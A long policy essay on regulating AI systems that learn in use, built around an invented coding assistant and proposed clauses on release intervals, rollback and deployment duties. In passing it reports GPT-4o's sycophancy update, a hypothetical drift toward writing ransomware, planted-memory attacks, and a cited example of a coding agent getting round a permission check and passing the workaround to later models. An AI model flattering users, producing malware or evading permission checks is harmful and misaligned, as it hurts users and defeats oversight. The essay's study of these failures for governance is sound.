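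Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a proposal that would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait substantially longer.

This proposal concerns a much stronger model helping to build the next one, not routine learning. CodeBot could update every night without triggering the wait, as long as no version was significantly more capable than what came before. The wait also wouldn't stop a company from selling its new model on the first day. A legislature that applied the 60-day wait to nightly learning would be using a figure chosen for a different danger.

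The two could overlap if a much stronger model also learned in use. In a literal sense, each version of Composer already helps improve the next. A statute with a waiting period should specify whether this kind of improvement counts.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company's safety and security staff may use the new model during that time. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

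Several critics think even the longer wait would achieve little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. Researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule applied to every small improvement. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, built by the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who would prefer Anthropic to stop, calculates more simply that 14-day waits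 for six generations of models would gain 84 days, even if all progress stopped during every wait.

It also matters when the 60-day wait begins. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that it begin only when the company releases the model to the public. Patel reasons that a company not confident enough to let customers use a model shouldn't let that model build its successor. Under this rule, the 60 days would also produce evidence from ordinary use. If the wait began when training ended, the model could sit unused for 60 days and nobody would learn any more about it, unless another rule required tests. However, starting the wait at release would give companies in a hurry a new reason to release powerful models early.

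### Fixes, stale systems and firms outside the rule

A rule that slows every change also slows repairs. Suppose a researcher finds on Monday that CodeBot will write working ransomware if the request is phrased as a unit test, and the next permitted release is on Sunday. A strict interval would leave the fault in place for six days, even if the provider had a fix on Monday. The law could allow an exception for emergencies, but a provider might then call every update a safety fix. The law can make this harder by requiring the fix to start from the version in use and leave out anything the system has learned since that version was released, so that a provider could not use the exception to release a week of ordinary learning.

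Ordinary users would lose something under a weekly limit, though not much on the figures available. Jackson and colleagues report that after Cursor's fast training, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains for Tab were larger. According to Jackson and colleagues, the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The limit would delay gains like these but not prevent them. The provider could also keep CodeBot current by adding documentation for new programming libraries to a searchable store every day, as long as it tested new versions with that store in place.

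Firms outside the rule are a bigger problem for a waiting period than for a limit on routine updates. If American companies wait 60 days before using each new model for research, Chinese companies may catch up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, doubts that the lead is long enough for that, and wants an international agreement. For coding assistants, the law could apply to every company that sells to customers in the country, wherever it is based, as EU product law does. Like a change plan, it would still miss people who retrain a downloaded model.

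Anthropic's chief executive thinks everyone should wait at least 60 days, but the company, whose own period is 14 days, has not chosen to wait that long alone. This is some evidence that limits need to be compulsory.

### A specimen clause for CodeBot

The clause below is an invented example. It combines a minimum interval with a distance limit:

> (1) A provider must leave at least seven days between releases of new weights for a covered system. Copies offered to the same customers count as one system. (2) Before each release, the provider must test the new version and the baseline on the same fresh material, using 2,300 prompts for each protected property. (3) If the new version does worse than the baseline at the two-sided 5% level, the provider must not release it, and no further learning may reach customers until an independent assessor has completed a full reassessment. (4) A reassessment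 does not change the baseline unless the regulator agrees. (5) Each week, the provider must also run 100 prompts on every instance whose stored memory has changed. (6) A provider may release a repair early if it corrects a fault that threatens serious harm, contains no other learning and passes the tests in paragraph (2). It must notify the regulator within 24 hours.

The clause has no separate limit on the size of an update, because the comparison with the baseline would usually detect a sufficiently large jump. The clause fixes the number of test prompts because a larger test would detect smaller rises, and a provider free to choose the number would have a reason to test as little as possible.

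CodeBot's compliance rate rises by 0.14 percentage points a week. The seven-day interval alone would not stop this, and the rate would reach 4.5% after 25 weekly releases. With the baseline test, there is a 64% chance that some version fails by the fourth week, when the true rate is about 1.6%, and a 95% chance by the sixth. The change plan detects the problem about as early, but it needs 70,000 prompts a week and this clause needs 4,600. However, this clause produces a false alarm about once in 40 weeks, because any clear rise triggers it, while the change plan is triggered only when the rate comes close to 2%. A full reassessment is an expensive response to a false alarm, so a drafter might let the provider repeat the test once with a larger sample.

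Paragraph (5) is aimed at instances like the security firm's, which complied with 10% of harmful requests because of its stored notes. A short test can detect a departure that large. If six or more harmful answers out of 100 counted as a failure, an instance with a 10% rate would fail about 94% of the time, while one still at 1% would fail only about once in 2,000 tests. After a failure, the provider would have to find out whether the firm's notes justified the difference. An instance that had moved only from 1% to 3% would nearly always pass.

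Under paragraph (6), the provider could release the ransomware fix on Monday night, once it had passed the tests. The provider would have to apply the fix to last Sunday's weights, without Monday's feedback. The tests, like the weekly ones, compare two versions on prompts that neither has seen before, so old results are not enough and the provider needs a copy of the original CodeBot that still runs.

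## Mandatory snapshots and rollback

If a later version turns out badly, the provider could replace it with the working copy of the original that it keeps for testing. A snapshot duty would require the provider to save such copies at regular intervals, and a rollback duty would require it to return to one when something goes wrong.

Change plans, procedure licences and limits on drift mostly try to stop a bad version before release, so they work only if somebody has chosen a test that reveals the fault. Rollback can undo a fault that nobody predicted, as long as somebody notices it. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because of a fault it had no release test for.

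### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* within days and a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to the first account, the cause was too much weight on short-term feedback. The second suggests, more tentatively, that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

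The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking direct help with harm. None measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well. Their approval was a poor test for sycophancy because the update had trained the model partly to win users' approval.

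OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, it knew from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable.

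A statute could therefore reasonably set one deadline for a stopgap and a later one for the full rollback. But OpenAI's case was easy because it knew which update had caused the problem, had a recent version to restore and controlled every copy. CodeBot's provider would be dealing with a fault that had built up over 180 nights.

### Why saving the weights is not enough

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed after 34 days. Second, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn and took 15 days to fix. Third, it told the model to keep its answers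 short, which hurt the quality of its code, and withdrew the instruction after four days.

Restoring old weights would not have fixed any of the three faults. They affected different users on different dates, so they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce them at first. A useful snapshot would include the prompts, settings and surrounding software, with a record of which customers had which combination.

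A fault can also pass from one model to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the "Nerdy" personality, whose reward encouraged talk of goblins, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit spread to responses without the personality, and model-written text containing it appeared in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and had the habit too, so rolling back the older model would not have fixed the newer one.

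Gong, Bi and colleagues call such a chain of descent a lineage in their September 2026 survey, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. In their example, a coding agent finds a way round a permission check, saves it as a skill and scores well with it. A later model then trains on the resulting work. Deleting the original episode leaves the workaround in both the skill and the later model.

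Gong and colleagues would link every accepted update to its source, its test results, its approver and everything that depends on it. These links form a graph in which the points are versions and stored items, and the lines show which came from which. When a fault appears, investigators follow the lines forward to find the descendants it may have reached. A line shows only a possible route, so they still have to test each descendant. They should keep separate records of the descendants they have tested and cleared, those they haven't tested and those they can't access. The provider isolates or retests the suspect descendants, keeps the abilities the fault did not affect, lets learning resume, and checks whether the fault comes back.

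The survey builds a framework from other people's research and reports no recovery of its own. It leaves open the question of when a failure is really gone and not just absent from the current tests. It also notes that the learning process itself can change. This matters for a rollback duty because if CodeBot returns to an old version but learns from the same reward, it will probably drift the same way again.

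### How well memory repair works

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes how summaries, cached outputs and skills can stay in use after someone corrects or deletes the stored item they came from. Stored memory may therefore not be easier to restore than weights, even though people can read it.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives an example. An agent working with office software had stored the wrong name for a button, and two further memories repeated the mistake. Wiping the whole memory produced a different wrong answer, because the agent lost useful context. Another method deleted exactly the three bad memories, yet the agent gave the same wrong answer again. The paper's own method, which traces what each memory depends on and replays the affected steps, got the right answer, though this is a single case chosen by the method's inventors.

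*MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. Where an attacker had planted a bad memory, repair removed it in 86.3% of cases but preserved the good memories the agent needed in only 62.5%. It did both in about 56%.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a test that scores recovery on one scale:

recovery = harmonic mean(share of bad entries removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to the bad entries' return

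Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. In *memorywire*'s test with 30 planted entries, the best of seven procedures deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. Scanning entries for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements. *memorywire* promotes a format that records sources, so the result favors its own proposal, but the gap is large. A snapshot duty should probably require providers to record each memory's source when they store it. Source records wouldn't catch the notes in the security firm's CodeBot, because the firm's trusted staff supplied them.

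*Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works on agent memory. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### Terms a rollback duty must settle

Engineers who plan for computer failures set a recovery time, meaning how long the service may take to return, and a recovery point, meaning how much recent work it may lose. A statute needs both figures, but *Always-On Agents* found neither in the research on agent memory.

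The recovery point depends on how often the provider saves. For CodeBot's weights, saving once a night is natural. If each copy takes a terabyte, a year of copies takes 365 terabytes, which would cost about $7,300 a month to store at a monthly price of $20 per terabyte. A company that retrains a large model every night can afford that. The provider could also keep only one older copy per week.

Customers' memories change by the minute, so the provider should log each change as it happens. Anthropic already does this for agents built on its platform, where, according to its *Memory Versions*, every change to a memory adds a version that records who made it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises the ability to roll back, but the website i-SCOOP notes that there is no dedicated restore function, so developers have to write the old content back themselves. i-SCOOP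 also says that versions are kept for 30 days, with recent ones kept longer. If a fault entered a memory in January and was discovered in June, there might be no clean version left to restore.

Longer retention also helps investigators. If a sudden fault entered during 180 nightly versions, they can find the first bad version in about eight tests by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. CodeBot drifted gradually and has no first bad version, so somebody has to decide how much drift is tolerable before choosing a copy to restore.

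The duty must also name who can order a rollback. The provider will usually notice a problem first, but it loses money by rolling back, so the regulator needs the power too. A customer should be able to restore its own memory without waiting for either. The regulator's order could take effect before any appeal, as long as the provider first saves the current version so that it can be restored if the order proves mistaken. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest circuit-breakers that would automatically pause or reverse learning when its course became unpredictable.

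Providers should have to rehearse rollbacks. An old copy may need software the provider has since replaced, or fail to read memories written in a newer format. Restoring old weights with newer memories also creates a combination that nobody has tested. Providers should find these problems in a drill on an isolated copy, before they face a 24-hour deadline to fix a live service.

### Existing powers to correct, recall or delete

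Article 20 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. Article 79 lets national authorities order that a risky system they find in breach be corrected, withdrawn or recalled, normally within 15 working days. Article 93 lets the Commission ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

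The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage app company, to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' consent.

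| Measure | Usual reason | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The system breaks the Act's requirements | Bring it into line |
| Withdrawal | The same | Stop supplying it |
| Recall | The same | Take it back, take it out of service or disable it |
| FTC deletion | The company misused data | Destroy the data and the models built from it |
| Rollback | The latest version behaves badly | Replace it with an earlier version |

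Rollback is the only correction that requires the company to have an earlier version ready. The AI Act lets a provider choose rollback, but it doesn't require the provider to keep working copies of old versions, only technical documents for ten years and logs for at least six months. A provider without a copy might have to switch the system off, and an authority may hesitate to order that when hospitals or employers depend on the system. Authorities can also do little about CodeBot's drift under the Act, because it imposes few duties that the provider of a coding assistant could breach.

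Deletion punishes a company for how it made a model, even if the model behaves well. For a learning system, deletion and rollback can work together. If CodeBot started learning from unlawfully collected data on the 40th night, every later version would derive partly from that data, and the FTC could order the provider to delete them all. If the provider had kept a copy from the 39th night, it could comply and still have a product.

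### Limits and partial replies

Rollback does not undo harm already done. Suppose CodeBot receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. Over 180 days of drift, it would comply with about 3,300 more of them than if its compliance rate had stayed at 1%, and the malware it wrote would still be in circulation after a perfect rollback. Gong and colleagues make the same point about a power grid, where reverting a bad control policy does not stop a blackout that is already spreading. Companies can avoid such harm only by catching the fault before release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

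Rolling back also erases useful learning. A provider that kept its users' feedback could correct the reward and retrain the restored version on that feedback, which should recover much of what was lost. Security fixes need more care. If training on the 100th night stopped CodeBot from writing ransomware disguised as a unit test, a version from the 21st night will write it again. The provider can keep each fix as a separate set of training examples, with a test for the fault, and reapply it after the rollback. Retraining may take too long in an emergency, so a filter would have to block such requests in the meantime.

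Snapshots are hard to reconcile with deletion. Under EU data protection law, people can demand that a company erase their personal data, but a snapshot may preserve that data. Even ordinary products keep some information after a user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. On Anthropic's platform, old versions of a memory remain after the memory is deleted, but a developer can redact a version, which removes its content and leaves the record of the change.

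Redaction suits stored memory. The provider could also keep a list of deletions and apply it to any snapshot before use. Neither method works for weights, since nobody can reliably remove one person's data from them. EU law exempts data from deletion when a company must process it to meet a legal obligation. A snapshot statute could rely on that exemption, but it should state this openly, set an end date and forbid any other use of the copies.

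A provider can't roll back weights that users have already downloaded. It can stop offering the faulty version, publish a warning and supply a replacement, but it can't make anyone install the replacement. It has more control over business customers that run copies under contract, and can require them to return to an earlier version.

### A specimen clause for CodeBot

No legislature has proposed this wording:

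> (1) Before each release, a provider must save the version in use, including its weights, shared index, prompts, settings, update rule and the software needed to run it. It must log every change to a customer's memory, with its source. (2) The provider must keep nightly copies for 90 days, weekly copies for two years, and the baseline for as long as it offers the system. (3) The regulator may order the provider to return to a named copy if it reasonably believes that the current version threatens serious harm. The provider must limit the harm within six hours and complete the return within 24, or suspend the service. It may appeal afterwards. A customer may restore its own memory at any time. (4) Before using a copy, the provider must reapply security fixes made since it was saved or block the requests they concern, repeat any deletions made since then, and test the result. (5) Learning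 may resume only when the provider has corrected the cause. Within 30 days, the provider must retest or withdraw anything derived from the faulty versions. (6) Every three months, the provider must rehearse a return to a copy that the regulator picks, and report the time taken and any failures.

Suppose an outside researcher discovers CodeBot's 4.6% compliance rate after the 180th night. The provider tests its stored copies (assuming they are genuine) and proposes restoring the weekly one from the 21st night, when the rate was 1.42%. That version would almost certainly pass the change plan's nightly test, but restoring it would discard 159 nights of learning. If the provider then resumed training with the same reward, CodeBot's rate would reach 2% again in 29 nights, so paragraph (5) requires the provider to correct the cause first.

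The rollback leaves the customers' memories in place. A bank's notes on its coding conventions are unrelated to the fault, and deleting them would annoy the bank for no benefit. But CodeBot wrote some notes itself after the 21st night, while it was becoming more permissive. The provider can use the log to find these, set aside any that concern permissions, and ask each customer to confirm them. The provider also has to test a sample of instances, because the old weights have never run with the newer notes.

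Restoring the shared weights would leave the security firm's standing permissions in place, so its instance would probably still comply more often than the others. If the firm discovered that a former employee had made up one of those permissions, it could restore the instance's memory to the day before the permission was added, but it would lose everything useful its staff had added since. Deleting only the false permission and whatever CodeBot had derived from it would keep more of those additions, if the log was complete enough to find it all.

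The provider may also have trained a smaller autocomplete model on answers that CodeBot's users accepted during those 159 nights. Rolling back CodeBot would not change the smaller model. Under paragraph (5), the provider could keep selling it for up to 30 days before having to retest or withdraw it. A drafter who thought that was too long could require the provider to suspend the model immediately.

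## Duties attached to the deployment instead of the model

If many customers' copies of CodeBot diverge as the security firm's copy did, a legislature might do better to regulate each deployment as a whole, including its model, tools, memory, permissions and setting.

Permissions can matter as much as memory. Suppose a bank lets CodeBot propose code changes for a programmer to review, while an online shop lets it install changes on live servers by itself. A mistake that the bank's programmer would catch in review could take the shop offline. Testing the model would not reveal this difference, because both customers use the same model.

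### Why learning weakens rules about models and companies

Rules about models rely on compute thresholds and pre-release audits, which can go out of date if, for example, a pharmaceutical company's copy slowly gains capabilities through its work there. Wilf-Townsend argued in December 2025 that if models develop according to how people use them, there will be at least as many models as users, which could end regulation by model.

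Rules about companies have a different weakness. AI developers are convenient to regulate because they both understand the models best and control them. If models learn in use, much of that control could pass to customers, who know far less about them. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be the person least able to detect it. Liability law determines who compensates the clients afterwards, but a preventive rule must specify which of the three has to check the model for discrimination.

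This argument applies best to copies that customers train themselves, because a licence could still limit how CodeBot's provider uses feedback to change the shared weights.

Wilf-Townsend weighs several responses without choosing one. Regulators could monitor models continuously, examine individual customers' versions, or restrict how developers let their models change, as a procedure licence would. Which option is practical depends partly on whether developers will host each customer's version. Wilf-Townsend also accepts that learning might be little more than better memory.

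### Abilities that do not come from the model

Even a model that never learns can become more capable in a customer's hands. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, sort such improvements by their source:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power on each answer. With one such technique, a model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models.
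- **Systems gain** comes from what someone builds around the model, such as tools, instructions or teams of agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from restricted things the developer never had, such as classified data or undisclosed software vulnerabilities.

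They expect that robot bodies, continual learning and the combined effects of many interacting systems may matter more in future.

The security firm could get all of the listed gains at once by letting CodeBot work on a problem for hours, connecting it to scanning tools, and giving it clients' unpublished vulnerability reports. The provider's evaluators never had those reports, so they could not have measured the combined effect.

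Goemans and colleagues would keep model testing and add other layers of governance. A company whose product is significantly more capable than the model inside it would run its own evaluations and add its own safeguards ("system governance"). Rules for agents would limit what each agent may access and require it to have an identifier. Companies that rent out computing power might look for signs of misuse, though Goemans and colleagues doubt that this would be legally and commercially workable. They say little about continual learning beyond monitoring after release. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome duties on its customers, but they don't propose relieving developers of their own duties.

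They also think that most products built on frontier models don't extend what the models can do, and that frontier safety practices may be neither feasible nor useful for those products. A deployment duty could therefore cover only instances with powerful tools, permissions or data.

### How ordinary memory changes an assistant

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants become less safe as they store information from ordinary work, with no attacker involved. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice keeps notes on a diabetic patient and, months later, includes her details in a reply to someone else with diabetes.

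Counting an assistant's mistakes over time would not prove that memory caused them. In one test, an assistant with memory processed 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse. Its violations increased over time, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

They saved copies of the memory at different stages and put the same questions to each copy, without letting the assistant store the questions. They also asked every question with the memory off. For office assistants, they attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the assistant answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved.

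Such failures tended to become more common as memory grew. Shuffling the tasks suggested that the accumulated content mattered more than its order. Some questions had already caused failures in a pilot, so the results don't show how common such failures are in real offices. A random set of questions showed the same trend, with lower failure rates.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), like Barez, doesn't count stored memory as learning. It warns that a law requiring recertification whenever an agent "learned" might require it when "the system has not changed at all". The weights have not changed, but the assistants in the experiment gave unsafe answers with the memory on that they did not give with it off. The objection is still a good reason not to require a full assessment whenever an agent stores something. A short retest would be enough unless it showed a change in behaviour.

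### What the duty could require

A duty could require the operator to keep the system within a stated list of tools, data and actions. Software outside the model should enforce the list, so that neither new weights nor a stored note can extend it. The security firm could register the client systems it has contracts to test, and CodeBot would be unable to connect to any others, even if further learning had made it more likely to try. This limit, like the fixed list modelled on EU machinery law, would not control what CodeBot writes.

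The operator could be required to retest a deployment after it accumulates a set amount of state, such as 500 stored notes. The number of notes is a crude measure, because one note recording a false permission can matter more than 499 notes on coding style. A new tool or permission should therefore also trigger a retest. The operator would log these changes, including who widened a permission and why.

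### Telling users that a system has changed

People who work with a system also need to know when its behaviour has materially changed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens when users can't tell why the same input now produces a different output. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. But notifying them of every update would make the important ones easy to miss.

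Their rule compares measurements taken at an update, *t*ᵢ, with those taken when the system went into use, *t*₀. The provider must disclose the update if

Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

where **m** is the list of measurements, Δ is a distance such as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is the threshold. The threshold lies inside the limits at which the system would need reassessment, so the rule catches changes that are permitted but that users would notice.

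Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a hospital that has spent eight months using software that advises whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or keep watching. A firmware upgrade alters the hospital's scanners, and the provider retrains the model to suit. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley would add a banner to the screen doctors already use, saying "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Doctors could click once to see what had changed and for whom, and auditors would get a fuller record.

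In one hypothetical case, a doctor still hasn't heard about the update four days after it and keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred. The provider can show that the software stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

Whether the banner appears depends on what the provider measures. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.93, the share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38, and the threshold for showing the banner is 0.05. If the provider measures only accuracy, the distance is 0.01 and doctors see no banner. If it measures both, the distance is 0.09 and the banner appears. The framework lets providers and deployers choose what to measure, so a statute should require some measurements of how the system treats particular groups.

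Nightly learning can also trigger too many notices if the duty compares each version with the original release. Suppose CodeBot ran commands without asking in 20% of tasks at release, the share rises by 0.1 percentage points a night, and users must be notified whenever it is more than five points above the release level. CodeBot would cross that threshold on the 51st night and stay above it, so users would get 130 notices by the 180th night. A drafter could instead compare each version with the behaviour users were last told about, which would produce three notices. The safety tests would still use the original baseline. Ferrario and Hatherley do not test whether notices help people use a changing system well, and leave that to future work.

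### Who should hold each duty

A duty attached to a deployment can fall on the customer who deploys the system or on the provider. If it falls on the provider, the provider must act for every customer, for example by testing each customer's instance.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties that the AI Act already places on deployers of high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. They must keep any logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system, but Article 26 doesn't require them to announce later changes in its behaviour.

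The article also does not mention retesting. But deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so a recruitment vendor could use those instructions to require a retest after every 1,000 applications. Nannini and colleagues read the Act's oversight rules as requiring providers to document whether learning changes the behaviour of the deployed instance.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the Act for relying largely on reports made before sale. It suggests that regulators continuously monitor how agents behave, which would require staff and technical infrastructure as well as new rules.

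### Hosted services, company copies and personal computers

If the provider hosts CodeBot, it can run the same test on every instance and compare the results. The customer knows which permissions its staff need. It makes sense for the provider to test and the customer to decide on permissions.

If the bank runs its own copy of CodeBot's weights and lets them learn from its programmers, the provider can no longer see what is happening. The amended AI Act deals with part of this problem for high-risk systems. When a company becomes the provider by substantially modifying such a system, the original provider must give it technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

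Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test for general-purpose models under which a modification creates a new model if it uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. If CodeBot's training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the bank's nightly updates take 10²¹ each, the bank would need 30,000 nights, or about 82 years, to reach that threshold, even if the updates were counted together. A better trigger would be control over learning, so that whoever decides when a copy learns would hold the provider's duties for that copy.

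An AI system on a personal computer may have no deployer. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, as reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, excludes anyone using a system for "a personal non-professional activity". A freelancer who uses CodeBot at home for paid work is therefore a deployer, but a hobbyist is not.

Few legislatures would want to inspect hobbyists' computers, but a legislature could require distributors to supply the software with limits on its permissions switched on, which users could then switch off. Online services could also require an identifier before dealing with an agent, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) would still let agents without identifiers use services, but financial services might limit how often these agents could make transactions.

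### Expertise, numbers and privacy

Many deployers couldn't carry out a demanding duty. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that mid-sized companies usually have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems they use. CERRE warns that treating customers as providers too readily could impose providers' duties on many organisations that merely use a general assistant, such as universities whose staff draft exam questions with it. The best solution is to give each party duties that match what it knows. The security firm knows whether it has a contract to attack a client's system, and the provider knows how to write and mark a test.

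There may also be too many instances to examine. By the formula used above for limits on updates, distinguishing the security firm's 10% compliance rate from the shared weights' 4.6% takes about 360 prompts with memory on and 360 with it off. The provider needs to run the memory-off half only once for all customers on the same version. If CodeBot had 50,000 customers and each needed one test a month, the provider would send about 600,000 prompts a day, or 0.15% of the number of requests that Cursor's Tab model handled.

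Handling false alarms would take more work. At the two-sided 5% level, about 1,250 unaffected instances would appear worse every month. If the duty covered only the 1,000 instances with the most powerful tools and permissions, there would be about 25 false alarms a month.

Identifiers could spare a regulator from having to inspect every AI instance. Chan and colleagues compare an instance's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An identifier could also link an agent to any others it had created. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that thieves could steal identifiers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says it is too early to know whether such schemes will work at scale.

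Privacy is harder to protect. The security firm's notes may reveal its clients' weaknesses, and a detailed log could be used to monitor the firm's staff. The provider can reduce the intrusion by running tests on a read-only copy of the memory and reporting only the number of failures. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved memories before the assistant answers, and it could run inside the customer's own system. It caught at least 97% of failures on questions it had not seen before, but that figure doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm. When an instance fails, somebody still has to read the notes, and that should normally be the customer's own staff.

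### A specimen clause for CodeBot

The following wording is invented for the example:

> (1) A deployer must list the tools, data and actions that each instance may use, and name a person who can change the list or stop the instance. The provider must enforce the list outside the model. (2) If an instance can act on outside systems, the provider must retest it after every 500 new stored notes and whenever the deployer adds a tool or permission, asking the same questions with the memory on and off. (3) If the instance does significantly worse with its memory on, the provider must show the named person which notes contributed. The instance may not act on outside systems until the deployer has confirmed, corrected or removed those notes. (4) The provider and deployer must log the changes they make to memory, tools and permissions, and keep the logs for two years. (5) The provider must tell users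 when a listed behaviour has moved by more than five percentage points since the last notice. (6) Whoever decides when a separate copy learns has the provider's duties for that copy. The original provider must supply fresh tests and disclose known faults. (7) Paragraphs (1) to (6) do not apply to private use, but anyone who distributes a covered system for private use must switch on limits on its tools and permissions before supplying it.

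Suppose the security firm stores its 500th note on the 180th night. In a typical test, CodeBot would give about 36 harmful answers out of 360 with the memory on and 17 with it off. The provider shows the named person the notes that caused the difference. The firm finds a signed contract for every authorisation except one, removes the note recording that one, and confirms the others. Its instance may still comply more often than other customers' instances, but it can connect only to the client systems on the list.

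The firm can do nothing about the 17 harmful answers that CodeBot gives without its memory, because they come from the shared weights. The bank's instance would probably pass the same comparison, because its notes cover only coding conventions. This retest therefore can't replace a comparison with the baseline.

If the bank moved to its own copy and let it learn, paragraph (6) would make the bank responsible for the retests. The bank would probably have to hire someone to run them, and a smaller firm might stay with the hosted version.

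## The case for inspecting periodically and legislating later

Some people think legislatures should wait before enacting rules like the specimen clauses for CodeBot. Those clauses set specific numbers, such as a 2% limit on harmful compliance, seven days between releases and a retest after 500 notes. A legislature that enacted them today would be choosing those numbers before anyone had run a frontier model that learns every night from millions of people.

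The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this case in August 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, under the subtitle "Locking in AI safety regulation now is a mistake." He argues that if a model changes every day because of the work it does, there is no longer a distinct moment between training and release. Nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in five or ten, he adds, so a regime fixed now would entrench an outdated and possibly counterproductive approach. If governments want to evaluate companies' models, Patel thinks monthly or quarterly risk inspections would make more sense.

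### Patel's change of mind in November

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel doesn't appear to have withdrawn the advice on regulation. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also still holds one premise of the August essay, that current models lack basic learning abilities.

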